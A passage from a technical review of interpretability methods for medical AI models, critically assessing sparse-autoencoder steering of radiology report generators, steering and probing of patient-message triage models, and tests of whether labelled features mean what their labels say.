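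On MIMIC-CXR, steering added about one false finding for every three reports and prevented one omission for every five. Total errors rose by 4%, but the GREEN score improved.

This can happen because recovering a missing finding raises M by one and lowers E by one, while adding a false finding only raises E by one. The draft with two matched findings, two missing ones and one false one scored 0.40. If steering recovers one missing finding but adds two false ones, M becomes 3 and E becomes 4. The score rises to 3/7, or 0.43, although the draft now has one more error. In general, recovering one finding while adding k false ones raises a draft's score as long as k is less than 1/GREEN, where GREEN is the draft's original score. A draft with RadVLM's average score of 0.277 could therefore gain up to three false findings for each recovered one and still score higher.

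Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed and added findings are. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that missing a collapsed lung is worse than adding a harmless remark about the heart. After examining where some of the features are active, they attribute the extra false findings to fuller reports with some repeated stock phrases. But they did not grade the 1,112 added findings by severity, and falsely reporting a collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary procedure.

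The IU-Xray result is more favourable. GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6 and total errors fell, although CheXbert fell from 49.2 to 47.0. Unsteered RadVLM missed three findings for every one it invented on IU-Xray, compared with 1.5 on MIMIC-CXR, so there was more to gain from fuller reports. The edit can therefore help on another institution's X-rays without new tuning. The team did not run the IU-Xray test on the other two models. It also gives no test-set error counts by type for them, so LLaVA-Rad's larger gain in GREEN could also have come with more false findings.

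### How far other metrics confirm the gain

The team used GREEN both to select the features and to evaluate the result, so the method could have found features that raise GREEN scores without improving the reports. They argue against this by noting that most of the other metrics also improved. RadGraph rose for all three models, as did RadCliQ, a metric fitted to radiologists' error counts.

These metrics are less independent than they seem. The team also used RadGraph, CheXbert and BERTScore to choose the steering settings, and RadCliQ combines versions of those three with a measure of word overlap. Testing on new cases rules out simple memorisation, but not a weakness that the metrics share. The team explains in an appendix that RadGraph and RadCliQ, like GREEN, penalise added content less than missed content. If so, all of them would tend to rise when a model writes fuller reports, and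 their agreement is little evidence that missing less content is worth adding more.

False findings, which increased most, are also the errors that metrics detect poorly. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark the errors in 624 drafts, three for each of 208 reports. Among drafts of the same report, GREEN scores were lower for those with more omissions (tau = −0.25). No metric correlated reliably with false findings, and GREEN's tau was −0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero. Across all drafts, RadGraph and BERTScore had no significant relation to the number of serious errors, and CheXbert scores were slightly higher for drafts with more errors.

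GREEN's error counts are also uncertain. In the test by Ostmeier and colleagues, its counts of false findings had an accuracy of only 34% against the average radiologist. But its total error count correlated with the radiologists' totals better than the GREEN score did, with a tau of 0.79 compared with 0.63. Steering slightly increased GREEN's total error count for RadVLM on MIMIC-CXR.

Report length is another possible explanation. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score well on GREEN, and its average report grew from 56 to 140 words, mostly through repetition. They proposed correcting the score by dividing GREEN by the draft's length relative to the radiologist's report whenever the draft is longer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give neither the corrected score nor the length of the steered reports.

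A metric that played no part in the selection would provide a better check. *RadMatch* (2026) describes one that matches reports finding by finding. On the radiologist-marked drafts from *RadEval*, its agreement with radiologists was more than twice that of the best earlier metric. A blinded reading by radiologists with access to the X-rays would be better still. The earlier SAE-Rad study by Abdulaal and colleagues had radiologists assess its reports, but the steering study did not.

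### Do the models share features?

The study found that boost features are similar across models, while suppress features are specific to each. The same feature number refers to different features in different dictionaries, so the team compared features by their effects. For each model and layer, they took up to 100 features of each kind, recorded which of the four error types each feature affected most, and compared the share of features in each error type between models. The overlap score is the sum of the smaller shares for each error type divided by the sum of the larger shares. If one model's features split evenly between false and missing findings, and another's split evenly among all four types, the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

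| Pair of models | Overlap of boost features | Overlap of suppress features |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 (0.60–0.75) | 0.42 (0.33–0.50) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.56–0.94) | 0.58 (0.45–0.71) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.65–0.80) | 0.41 (0.25–0.62) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, based on only four layers. The team reports that the intervals for boost and suppress features never overlap, but those for RadVLM and CheXOne do.

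This comparison doesn't show that the models share features, because two models can have boost features with the same mix of effects even if the features represent different things. If almost any disturbance adds false findings, as the layer 24 result suggests, most ablated features would appear to prevent false findings in every model, and the boost lists would look alike for that reason alone.

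The team offers another explanation, based on the passages that most activate 12 of RadVLM's features. Boost features tend to be active where the text follows habits that radiologists share, such as going through the lungs, heart and bones in order. Suppress features tend to be active on stock phrases, such as a string of negatives at the end of a report, and each model might have its own stock phrases. The explanation is plausible, but the team gives such passages only for RadVLM. Either way, a developer would have to screen features for each new model.

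### Errors that remain

Steered RadVLM reports on MIMIC-CXR contain an average of 4.8 significant errors as measured by GREEN, up from 4.6 before steering. Published examples from IU-Xray show both the gains and the remaining problems.

For one patient, the unsteered report left out a dialysis catheter, and the steered report described a catheter with its tip in the correct place. For another, steering removed a false mention of an enlarged heart. A third patient had a heart at the upper limit of normal size and a dense nodule in the right lung, probably from an old infection. Steering improved the description of the heart, and the GREEN score rose from 0 to 0.75, but the steered report still described the lungs as clear and didn't mention the nodule.

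Steering also added errors to some reports that had been correct. In the report on a patient with a slightly enlarged heart, it added a compressed vertebra that the radiologist had not reported, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.50. In another case, it added fluid around the lung and a partial lung collapse to an accurate report on a normal chest, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that a user who wants fewer false findings could adjust α on local cases. A hospital that tried this would need radiologists to count the false findings, since the metrics don't track them reliably. It would also have to decide how many false findings to accept for each omission that steering prevents.

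## Steering triage models to catch missed emergencies

Steering is easier to evaluate in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, than in radiology reports. Physicians can label each triage message in advance, and researchers can count the hazards that a model misses, whereas steering a radiology report can add one finding and remove another, which makes it hard to judge whether the report has improved. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for correcting missed hazards in two open models. The most successful one corrected 19 of the 79 hazards that one model had missed. A probe on the same model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, and the researchers conclude that language models contain knowledge that they don't use in their answers.

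### The cases and the models

The 400 cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 short cases, of which 132 describe a hazard and 68 are harmless. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contain a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case. The hazards include severe allergic reactions and obstetric emergencies, but 16 of the hazard cases are about whether patients take their medicines as prescribed and 21 are about privacy.

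Each model received a case and instructions to decide whether the case contained a clinical hazard and to recommend an action. The models replied in free text because a multiple-choice format can change how well a model appears to triage. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines that effect. A parser then searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", and any match counted as a detected hazard.

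Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases (16%). The other model, Steerling-8B, detected 51 hazards (35%) and wrongly flagged 78 harmless cases (30%). On the real messages alone, Steerling flagged 33% of the hazards and 33% of the harmless messages, so a flag there did not indicate that a patient was at higher risk.

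### Steering named concepts

Steerling is a concept bottleneck model. Its developer, Guide Labs, trained it to pass information through 33,732 named medical concepts, so nobody has to extract and name features afterwards. The model gives each concept a strength s between 0 and 1 and adds up the concepts' directions e:

f = Σ s_c e_c

The model's later computation uses f, so a researcher can steer the model by overwriting the strength of chosen concepts with a fixed value α. For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts whose average strength differed most between caught and missed hazards in the other cases. They tried five values of α from 0 to 1.

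The best setting was α = 0, which switches the hazard concepts off. In the physician-written cases, this corrected 17 of Steerling's 85 misses but lost 25 of its 47 correct detections. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference between the two interventions was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

The concepts seem to carry little of the information Steerling uses. Of all the concept strengths in the study, 99.92% were below 0.01. The chosen concepts had an average strength of 0.053 in caught hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so adjusting a missed case to match a caught one hardly changes anything. Setting α to 1 makes too large a change, since the highest strength the model ever produced by itself was 0.63.

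Steerling's weak baseline also limits what we can conclude from this experiment. If an intervention only made the model answer again at random, flagging 36% of cases as it did for the physician-written hazards, it would correct about 30 of the 85 missed hazards and lose about 30 of the 47 correct detections. Intervening on random concepts came close to that, correcting 26 and losing 29. Steerling also chose its words partly at random in the original run, so some answers would change on a second run even without steering. The experiment needed such a run to measure how many.

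### Steering SAE features

For Qwen, the team trained an SAE on layer 14, in the middle of the model. They found 3,695 features that differed significantly between hazards and harmless cases. They then clamped the top 20, fixing each at its average value in the hazards that Qwen had caught. Clamping them at this value or at twice this value did not change any detections, and neither did clamping random features.

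Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. A poorly trained SAE is a simpler explanation. Theirs had 16,384 features and about 117 million weights, but they trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases. The MAIRA-2 dictionary had the same number of features but was trained on 34.7 million activations. Basu's SAE was also much less sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active per token, compared with 256 for MAIRA-2. If Qwen's hazard information was spread over hundreds of active features, fixing the values of 20 may hardly have changed the activation.

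A software error that kept the edit from reaching the model could also explain a result of exactly zero in every condition, including the random one. The paper doesn't report how far the edit moved the activations, which would show whether this happened. The null result is therefore weak evidence about steering with a well-trained dictionary. Even with better dictionaries, SAE features are not an especially strong steering tool. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that even simple baselines steer language models better.

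### Steering from missed towards caught hazards

The other two methods don't need named concepts or features. The first uses the logit lens, which takes the activation at some layer and computes which word the model would write next if that layer were the last. The team tracked six words, including "911", "emergency" and "ambulance", which never ranked near the top of the predictions. At the final layer, their average rank out of 152,064 possible tokens was 13,380 for caught hazards and 16,370 for missed ones.

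Basu and colleagues infer that Qwen handles hazards through patterns spread across the activation rather than through specific words. But the logit lens at the end of the prompt predicts only the first word of the reply, and few replies would begin with "ambulance". The ranks were more useful for choosing a layer, since the gap between caught and missed hazards, relative to its spread, was largest at layer 22.

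At that layer, the team added α times this direction, which runs from missed to caught hazards, to the activation at the last token:

d = (m_caught − m_missed) / ‖m_caught − m_missed‖

Here m_caught and m_missed are the average activations for the 65 caught and 79 missed hazards, and the division gives d a length of 1. The method is ordinary steering, though the paper calls it activation patching, a term that usually means copying an activation from one run into another.

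The fourth method, the "truthfulness separator vector", uses the same formula at layer 23, where a probe had performed best. The study therefore compares three kinds of intervention, one of them at two neighbouring layers. At α = 5, the net gain was 11 cases at layer 22 and 10 at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
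| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, separating vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, separating vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
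| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

At its highest strength, the separating vector raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%. The random direction did worse at α = 5, so the gain probably isn't just the effect of disturbing the model. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10.

Even so, the gain may be smaller for new patients. The researchers built the vector from all 144 hazards and tested it on the same 144, and they report no test on other cases. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, so the averages of two small groups will differ in many ways specific to those groups, and a vector built from the difference will partly reflect them. The vector's AUROC of 0.814 for separating caught from missed hazards may be too high for the same reason.

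The results also leave out the 256 harmless cases. A vector that makes Qwen more likely to write "call 911" could correct missed hazards but also raise false alarms. A hospital could get the same trade-off by telling the model to be more cautious, so the net gain of 15 can't show that steering made Qwen better at distinguishing hazards from harmless messages.

The small changes at α = 1 may not come from steering. Qwen chose words partly at random in the original replies, but always wrote the most probable word in these steering runs. If the team compared the steered replies with the original ones, as the unchanged totals of 65 and 79 suggest, this change in how Qwen chose words would alone have changed some answers in both directions.

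### What counted as a miss

The parser wrongly counted many hazards as missed by Qwen. It recognised "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural wording because the prompt says a care coordinator has passed on the message. It also didn't list "contact doctor", the prompt's own example of a recommended action.

A refined parser, reported in the appendix, raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% (65 hazards detected) to 72.9% (105 detected, 39 missed). If the refined parser kept all the original detections, about half of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed had received a reply that recommended suitable action in words the original parser did not recognize. Steerling's sensitivity rose less, from 35% to 43%.

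The parser could bias the estimated effects of steering, although Basu and colleagues say it doesn't, because it scored steered and unsteered replies the same way. Its scores also determined which cases went into m_caught and m_missed. If the two groups differ partly in wording, the vector will partly represent wording, and steering along it could change "contact the provider" to "call your doctor". The parser would count that as a corrected hazard even though the advice was the same. Scoring the steered replies with the refined parser, or having physicians read the 19 corrected ones, would show how often this happened.

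### The claimed gap between knowledge and action

The researchers base their central argument on probes. They trained one at each layer of Qwen to predict the physicians' labels from the layer's activations, averaged over all input tokens. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the cases, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until they had tested every case once. The probe at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982.

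A simple classifier can tell from Qwen's activations whether a case is hazardous, yet Qwen recommends action for only 45% of hazards. The paper argues that Qwen must therefore represent this information but fail to use it in its replies. It calls this failure the knowledge-action gap and puts its size at 53 percentage points. Since none of the four methods closed the gap, the paper suggests that it may be a basic property of models that generate text one token at a time.

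The 53-point gap is an AUROC of 98.2% minus a sensitivity of 45.1%, but sensitivity, unlike AUROC, ignores harmless cases. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the AUROC of Qwen's replies is (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or 0.65. The gap between the two AUROCs is therefore 0.33.

The probe at layer 23 classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, making 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 90%. Qwen's sensitivity with the refined parser was 73%, so the gap is at least 17 points, about a third of the published gap.

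Part of the remaining gap between the probe and Qwen may come from a difference in instructions. The probe learned what the physicians counted as a hazard, including privacy breaches, from about 320 labelled cases per round. Qwen received only a general instruction to look for a "clinical hazard", with no examples, so it may not have counted privacy breaches. Giving Qwen a few labelled examples in the prompt would be a fairer test of how well it can use the information it has.

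Failed steering is also weak evidence for the argument. If a probe detects something that merely accompanies hazards, such as the words in the message, there is no reason to expect that steering the model along a related direction will change its advice. Vankadaru and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they altered neurons that predicted wrong medical answers and the answers didn't improve.

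### How much the probe owes to the source of the text

The probe could use the source of a case as a clue to whether it is a hazard, much as it could with the pooled question sets in the study by Vankadaru and colleagues. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that recognised only the source, and rated every physician-written case as riskier than every real message, would therefore separate many of the hazards from the harmless cases.

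Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 harmless cases gives 36,864 pairs. The table shows how this classifier would rank the two cases in each pair, with half credit for ties.

| Hazard from | Harmless case from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Real message | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | Right | 24,816 |
| Physician | Physician | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | Tie | 4,488 |
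| Real message | Real message | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | Tie | 1,128 |
| Real message | Physician | 12 × 68 = 816 | Wrong | 0 |

Its AUROC would be 30,432/36,864, or 0.83. Many of the 3,695 significant SAE features could likewise reflect scripted text rather than danger.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the probe's AUROC within each source, but the published figures limit how low it could be. If the researchers computed the AUROC over all 400 cases together, a score of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 680 of the 36,864 pairs wrongly. Even if all those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC within that source would be 0.92. The source of the text therefore inflates the score but can't explain all of it.

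The limit for real messages is much looser because there are only 2,256 such pairs, and 680 errors among them would give an AUROC of 0.70. The probe might do far better, but any estimate from 12 hazards would be imprecise. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a probe that missed all 12 real hazards and made three other errors would still be right in 96.25% of all cases.

The probe can also use the choice of words as a clue. It already had an AUROC of 0.96 at Qwen's first layer, where the model has done little processing and the averaged activations mostly record which words a message contains. By the same calculation as before, the first-layer probe must score at least 0.85 within the physician-written cases. Vocabulary thus seems to account for most of the probe's success, and 23 further layers add only 0.02. This evidence doesn't establish that Qwen "knows" a message is dangerous, because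 the probe may just be detecting words such as "overdose". A classifier trained on the words alone, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses as a control, would show how much the activations add.

Words that identify hazards in scripted cases may identify them poorly in real messages. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the same group later studied 2,000 messages from Medicaid patients, 165 of which contained a hazard. Colloquial language appeared in 59.1% of the 2,000 messages, compared with 19.5% of 41 scripted cases. The team trained two classifiers on 570 real messages and tested them on the 2,000. One used word counts and had an AUROC of 0.59. The other used embeddings from a small language model, which makes it fairly similar to a probe, and had an AUROC of 0.61.

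Large commercial models showed the same difference. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 81.5% of the hazards in the scripted cases but 29.7% of those in the real messages, and GPT-5.5 fell from 85.2% to 32.1%. A score based mainly on scripted hazards therefore poorly predicts how well a model will detect hazards in real messages to a clinic. These experiments didn't test probes on Qwen, so they don't show what its activations contain.

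### Other reports of models that detect but don't act

Like *Interpretability without actionability*, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model's behaviour can fail to reflect an internal signal. It describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that separates answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 97.4%. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. By the post's counts, it also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to the signal the probe detected.

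This experiment's data has a similar weakness. The answerable questions came from trivia collections, while other researchers had constructed the unanswerable ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the type of question. The post warns that the direction could represent something like plausibility.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in the text that models write. The team tested retrieval-augmented models, which look up documents before answering. They planted misleading documents among sound ones in six invented conversations on health, finance and other subjects. The model first had to reconcile the conflicting evidence and then, in the next turn, recommend an action.

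A keyword search recorded whether the model acknowledged the conflict, and a small language model labelled the final advice as dangerous or not. Human annotators also labelled a sample. The last column of the table uses the human labels and gives the rate of dangerous advice when the model acknowledged the conflict minus the rate when it did not.

| Model | Acknowledged the conflict | Dangerous advice (automated judge) | Difference after acknowledgement (human labels) |
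|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% | −2.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% | −2.2 points |

Acknowledging a conflict made almost no difference to the safety of the advice. Models often mentioned the conflicting evidence and then recommended the dangerous action anyway. Among human-labelled conversations in which the model acknowledged the conflict, the share that ended this way rose from 33% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 91% for one with 32 billion parameters, though there were few such conversations. A caveat in a draft therefore gives a clinician no evidence that the recommendation takes it into account.

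The measurements are rough. The automated judge rated about three times as many replies dangerous as people did, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41–68% of the recorded acknowledgements. For this reason, Yu and colleagues call their work a qualitative diagnosis. The pattern in the human labels is more trustworthy than the judge's percentages.

Their evidence about the models' internals is weaker still. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the reconciliation turn predicted with 64.5% accuracy whether the later advice would be dangerous, where guessing gives 50%. It did best at the first layer, which again points to wording. In 100 replies, the model's attention to words such as "conflicting" was two to four times as high when its advice was dangerous as when it was safe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the failure probably arises when the model selects an action, but they didn't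 intervene on the activations to test this.

Prompting can reduce dangerous replies without access to the model's internals. When the prompt told Qwen2.5 7B that it could express uncertainty, the share of replies that people rated dangerous fell from 15% to 8%, and needless refusals didn't increase. The same instruction didn't help Llama 3 8B, according to the automated judge, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

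### Using the probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest several approaches, including further training and steering at several layers at once, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did for radiology reports. They also propose leaving the model's answer unchanged and using the probe as an independent safety monitor that sends likely errors to a person.

A simple version would raise an alert whenever the probe detected a hazard and the model's reply recommended no action. On the study's cases, this would work much better than steering. The probe made 15 errors in all, so it must have detected at least 64 of the 79 hazards that the original parser counted as missed, with at most 15 false alerts. The strongest steering corrected 19. Such alerts also don't depend on the disputed claim about knowledge.

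But 36% of the study's cases were hazards, and most of those were scripted. Hazards are rarer in a real inbox, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct, and they may be harder to recognise. In the later study, Basu and colleagues set the word-count classifier to catch 85.5% of the hazards in real messages. It then flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, fewer than one in ten of them correctly, and still missed 12 hazards. Qwen missed only nine hazards in the first study's real messages, too few to tell whether a probe on Qwen would do better. A fair test would train the probe and a plain text classifier on the same real messages. If the text classifier did as well, a clinic could use it with any vendor's model, without access to activations.

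## Checking that a feature means what its label says

If a clinic bases an alarm, an audit or an edit on a labeled feature, the label needs to be right. Suppose a feature in a model that drafts X-ray reports is labeled "pneumothorax" (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). The feature might respond to the chest drains that doctors use to treat a pneumothorax, or only to large pneumothoraces. It might also track pneumothorax well but not affect what the model writes. Each of these faults needs a different test. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible, so the clinic should decide before each test what result would count as failure.

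### Precise but often inactive

To check whether a feature is active only when the concept is present, clinicians can read a random sample of the cases that activate it, including weak activations. The share of these cases that show the concept is the feature's precision. To check whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, they have to start from confirmed cases of the concept. The share of those that activate the feature is its sensitivity.

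In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 300 show a pneumothorax. The feature is active on 200 of those 300 and on 10 of the other 9,700. Its precision is 200/210, or 95%, but its sensitivity is only 67%.

The detection score used in automated interpretation would hardly reflect this problem. In a balanced test of 100 active and 100 inactive X-rays, about 95 of the active ones would show a pneumothorax. Only about one of the inactive ones would, because the 100 missed cases are scattered among 9,790 inactive X-rays. A judge that applied the label without error would therefore give it an F1 of 0.97.

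Suppose the hospital uses the feature as a monitor, which raises an alert when the feature is active but the draft doesn't mention a pneumothorax. The drafts leave out 70 of the 300 pneumothoraces. If the feature missed cases at random, the monitor would catch about 47 of these omissions. But small pneumothoraces are harder to see, so the feature and the draft may miss the same ones. The table assumes the feature is active on 30% of small pneumothoraces and 85% of large ones, whether or not the draft mentions them.

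| Pneumothorax | Cases | Feature active | Left out of draft | Monitor catches | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Large | 200 | 170 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 300 | 200 | 70 | 32 | 38 |

The monitor detects only 46% of the cases that drafts leave out. Radiologists might not notice, because at least three-quarters of its alerts are right (32 true alerts and at most 10 false ones). They might start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The hospital should therefore set its minimum sensitivity specifically for these omitted cases.

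In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed cases in a general language model without using feature names. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They tested a Google dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

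Ten passages give only a rough estimate. A feature that responds to 80% of similar passages would respond to five or fewer out of ten about once in 30 tests, so chance may explain some of the 82. It can't plausibly explain the 23, since such a feature would respond to two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tests. Poorly generated passages don't seem to be the explanation either. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

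About 94% of the well-named features therefore passed a fairly lenient test. But the team had to exclude almost 80% of the features it sampled, because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. A feature for an uncommon finding could easily be among those excluded. The test also uses passages that resemble the feature's own examples, so a feature that responds to "pneumothorax" but never to "collapsed lung" could pass. A hospital would still need to check features against confirmed cases.

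Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for mathematics that is inactive on algebra. Similarly, a pneumothorax feature might be inactive when another feature represents "pneumothorax after a biopsy". An auditor can look for other features that are active on the missed cases and test them together with the original feature as one detector, though each added feature may add false alarms.

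### Ablating and amplifying the feature

To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers ablate it in cases where it is active and count how many reports lose the finding. They also amplify it in cases without the finding and count how many reports gain it. They repeat both edits with random features that are active about as often and as strongly, because almost any edit changes some reports.

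Suppose ablating the pneumothorax feature removes the finding from 40 of 200 reports. If 99 random features are then ablated one at a time, and none of these ablations removes the finding from more than six reports, the original result is unlikely to be chance. But the pneumothorax feature fails the test if 20 of the random ablations remove the finding from 40 reports or more.

Some features clearly pass this check. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word. Ablating such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. As a control, they ablated random features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests on five language models, ablating the single-word features had a significantly larger effect than the control.

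Features that predict errors or risk have done much worse. Clamping SAE features in the triage study changed nothing, and ablating high-INR features had no clear effect on the health-record model's response to warfarin. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ablated each of the 500 error-related features they had shortlisted at layer 16 of RadVLM. Most of these ablations had hardly any effect on the type of error plotted.

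Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit on multiple-choice questions in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They used two small Gemma 3 models, Google's dictionaries and eight question sets, one of which, Med-HALT, is medical. They pooled the results of their edits, so they give no separate figure for medicine. Med-HALT would be an odd basis for one anyway, because the two models got only 6.3% and 11.5% of its four-option questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Something about the questions must systematically lead the models to wrong options.

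Classifiers that used the features at the last token of the prompt predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.715, and 0.809 on Med-HALT. The team then removed features that tracked superficial properties, such as the letter of the right answer, the prompt template, the order of the options or the length of the text. This and further selection reduced 81,304 candidate features to 55.

The researchers edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one of three amounts. They measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. As a control, they edited randomly chosen features that were active on the same kinds of questions.

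| Features and edited text | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, answer options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, answer options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

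Editing the selected features in the question and answer options shifted the margin more than editing random ones, and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.189% against 0.058%). Both differences were statistically significant. But the edits to selected features also made about as many right answers wrong, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-question pairs. At the last token, editing random features had the larger effect on the margin. The audit covers only small models and single-feature edits, so it doesn't rule out better results from editing several features together.

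A null result from ablation can also mean that other features carry the same information, as with the many traces of race in hospital notes. And a feature can steer a model well even though ablating it does nothing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows how this can happen in a small artificial model whose true features he knew. The model may store two concepts in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A dictionary entry at (1, 0) lies on the line through both, but it is active only for the first concept because the encoder has no negative outputs. Ablating the entry therefore has no effect on the second concept, but subtracting (1, 0) from the activation still steers the model towards it.

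In Bal's well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true direction were never active when the concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. When he tested a published dictionary for GPT-2, an early language model, one of the seven features that matched a concept had no causal effect. Seven features are too few to give a reliable rate, but a clinic should still test the exact use it has in mind, because monitoring needs a feature that is active in the right cases and steering needs a direction that changes the output as intended.

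### Random dictionaries as a control

Comparing a feature with random features from the same dictionary shows whether it stands out. To test whether training the dictionary added anything, researchers fix part of an SAE at random values, train the rest, and run the same tests on the result. If its features score as well as those of the fully trained SAE, a high score is little evidence that training has found the model's own concepts.

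Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values. Another, called soft-frozen, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above. A third kept the encoder fixed instead.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
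|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a chosen fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures seem to come from the soft-frozen version, in which directions can be partly learned. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 numbers, where two random directions have a similarity close to zero. The small gaps therefore show that it is easy to score well on these measures, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

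The clinical studies with such controls also have mixed results. In the billing-code study, a random dictionary did much worse than a trained one at explaining highlighted stop words, but the two experts found the random dictionary's features almost as easy to understand.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most common directions. The artificial data packed 3,200 directions into only 100 numbers, so these percentages may not apply to a real model. If the same pattern holds in real models, an SAE trained on X-rays would be least reliable for rare findings, even with a good reconstruction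 score.

### Stability across runs, hospitals and updates

If a feature appears in only one of several dictionaries trained on the same activations, an auditor has reason to doubt that it is a basic unit of the model. To check whether a feature recurs, researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting weights and look for a feature with nearly the same direction in each new dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred between runs.

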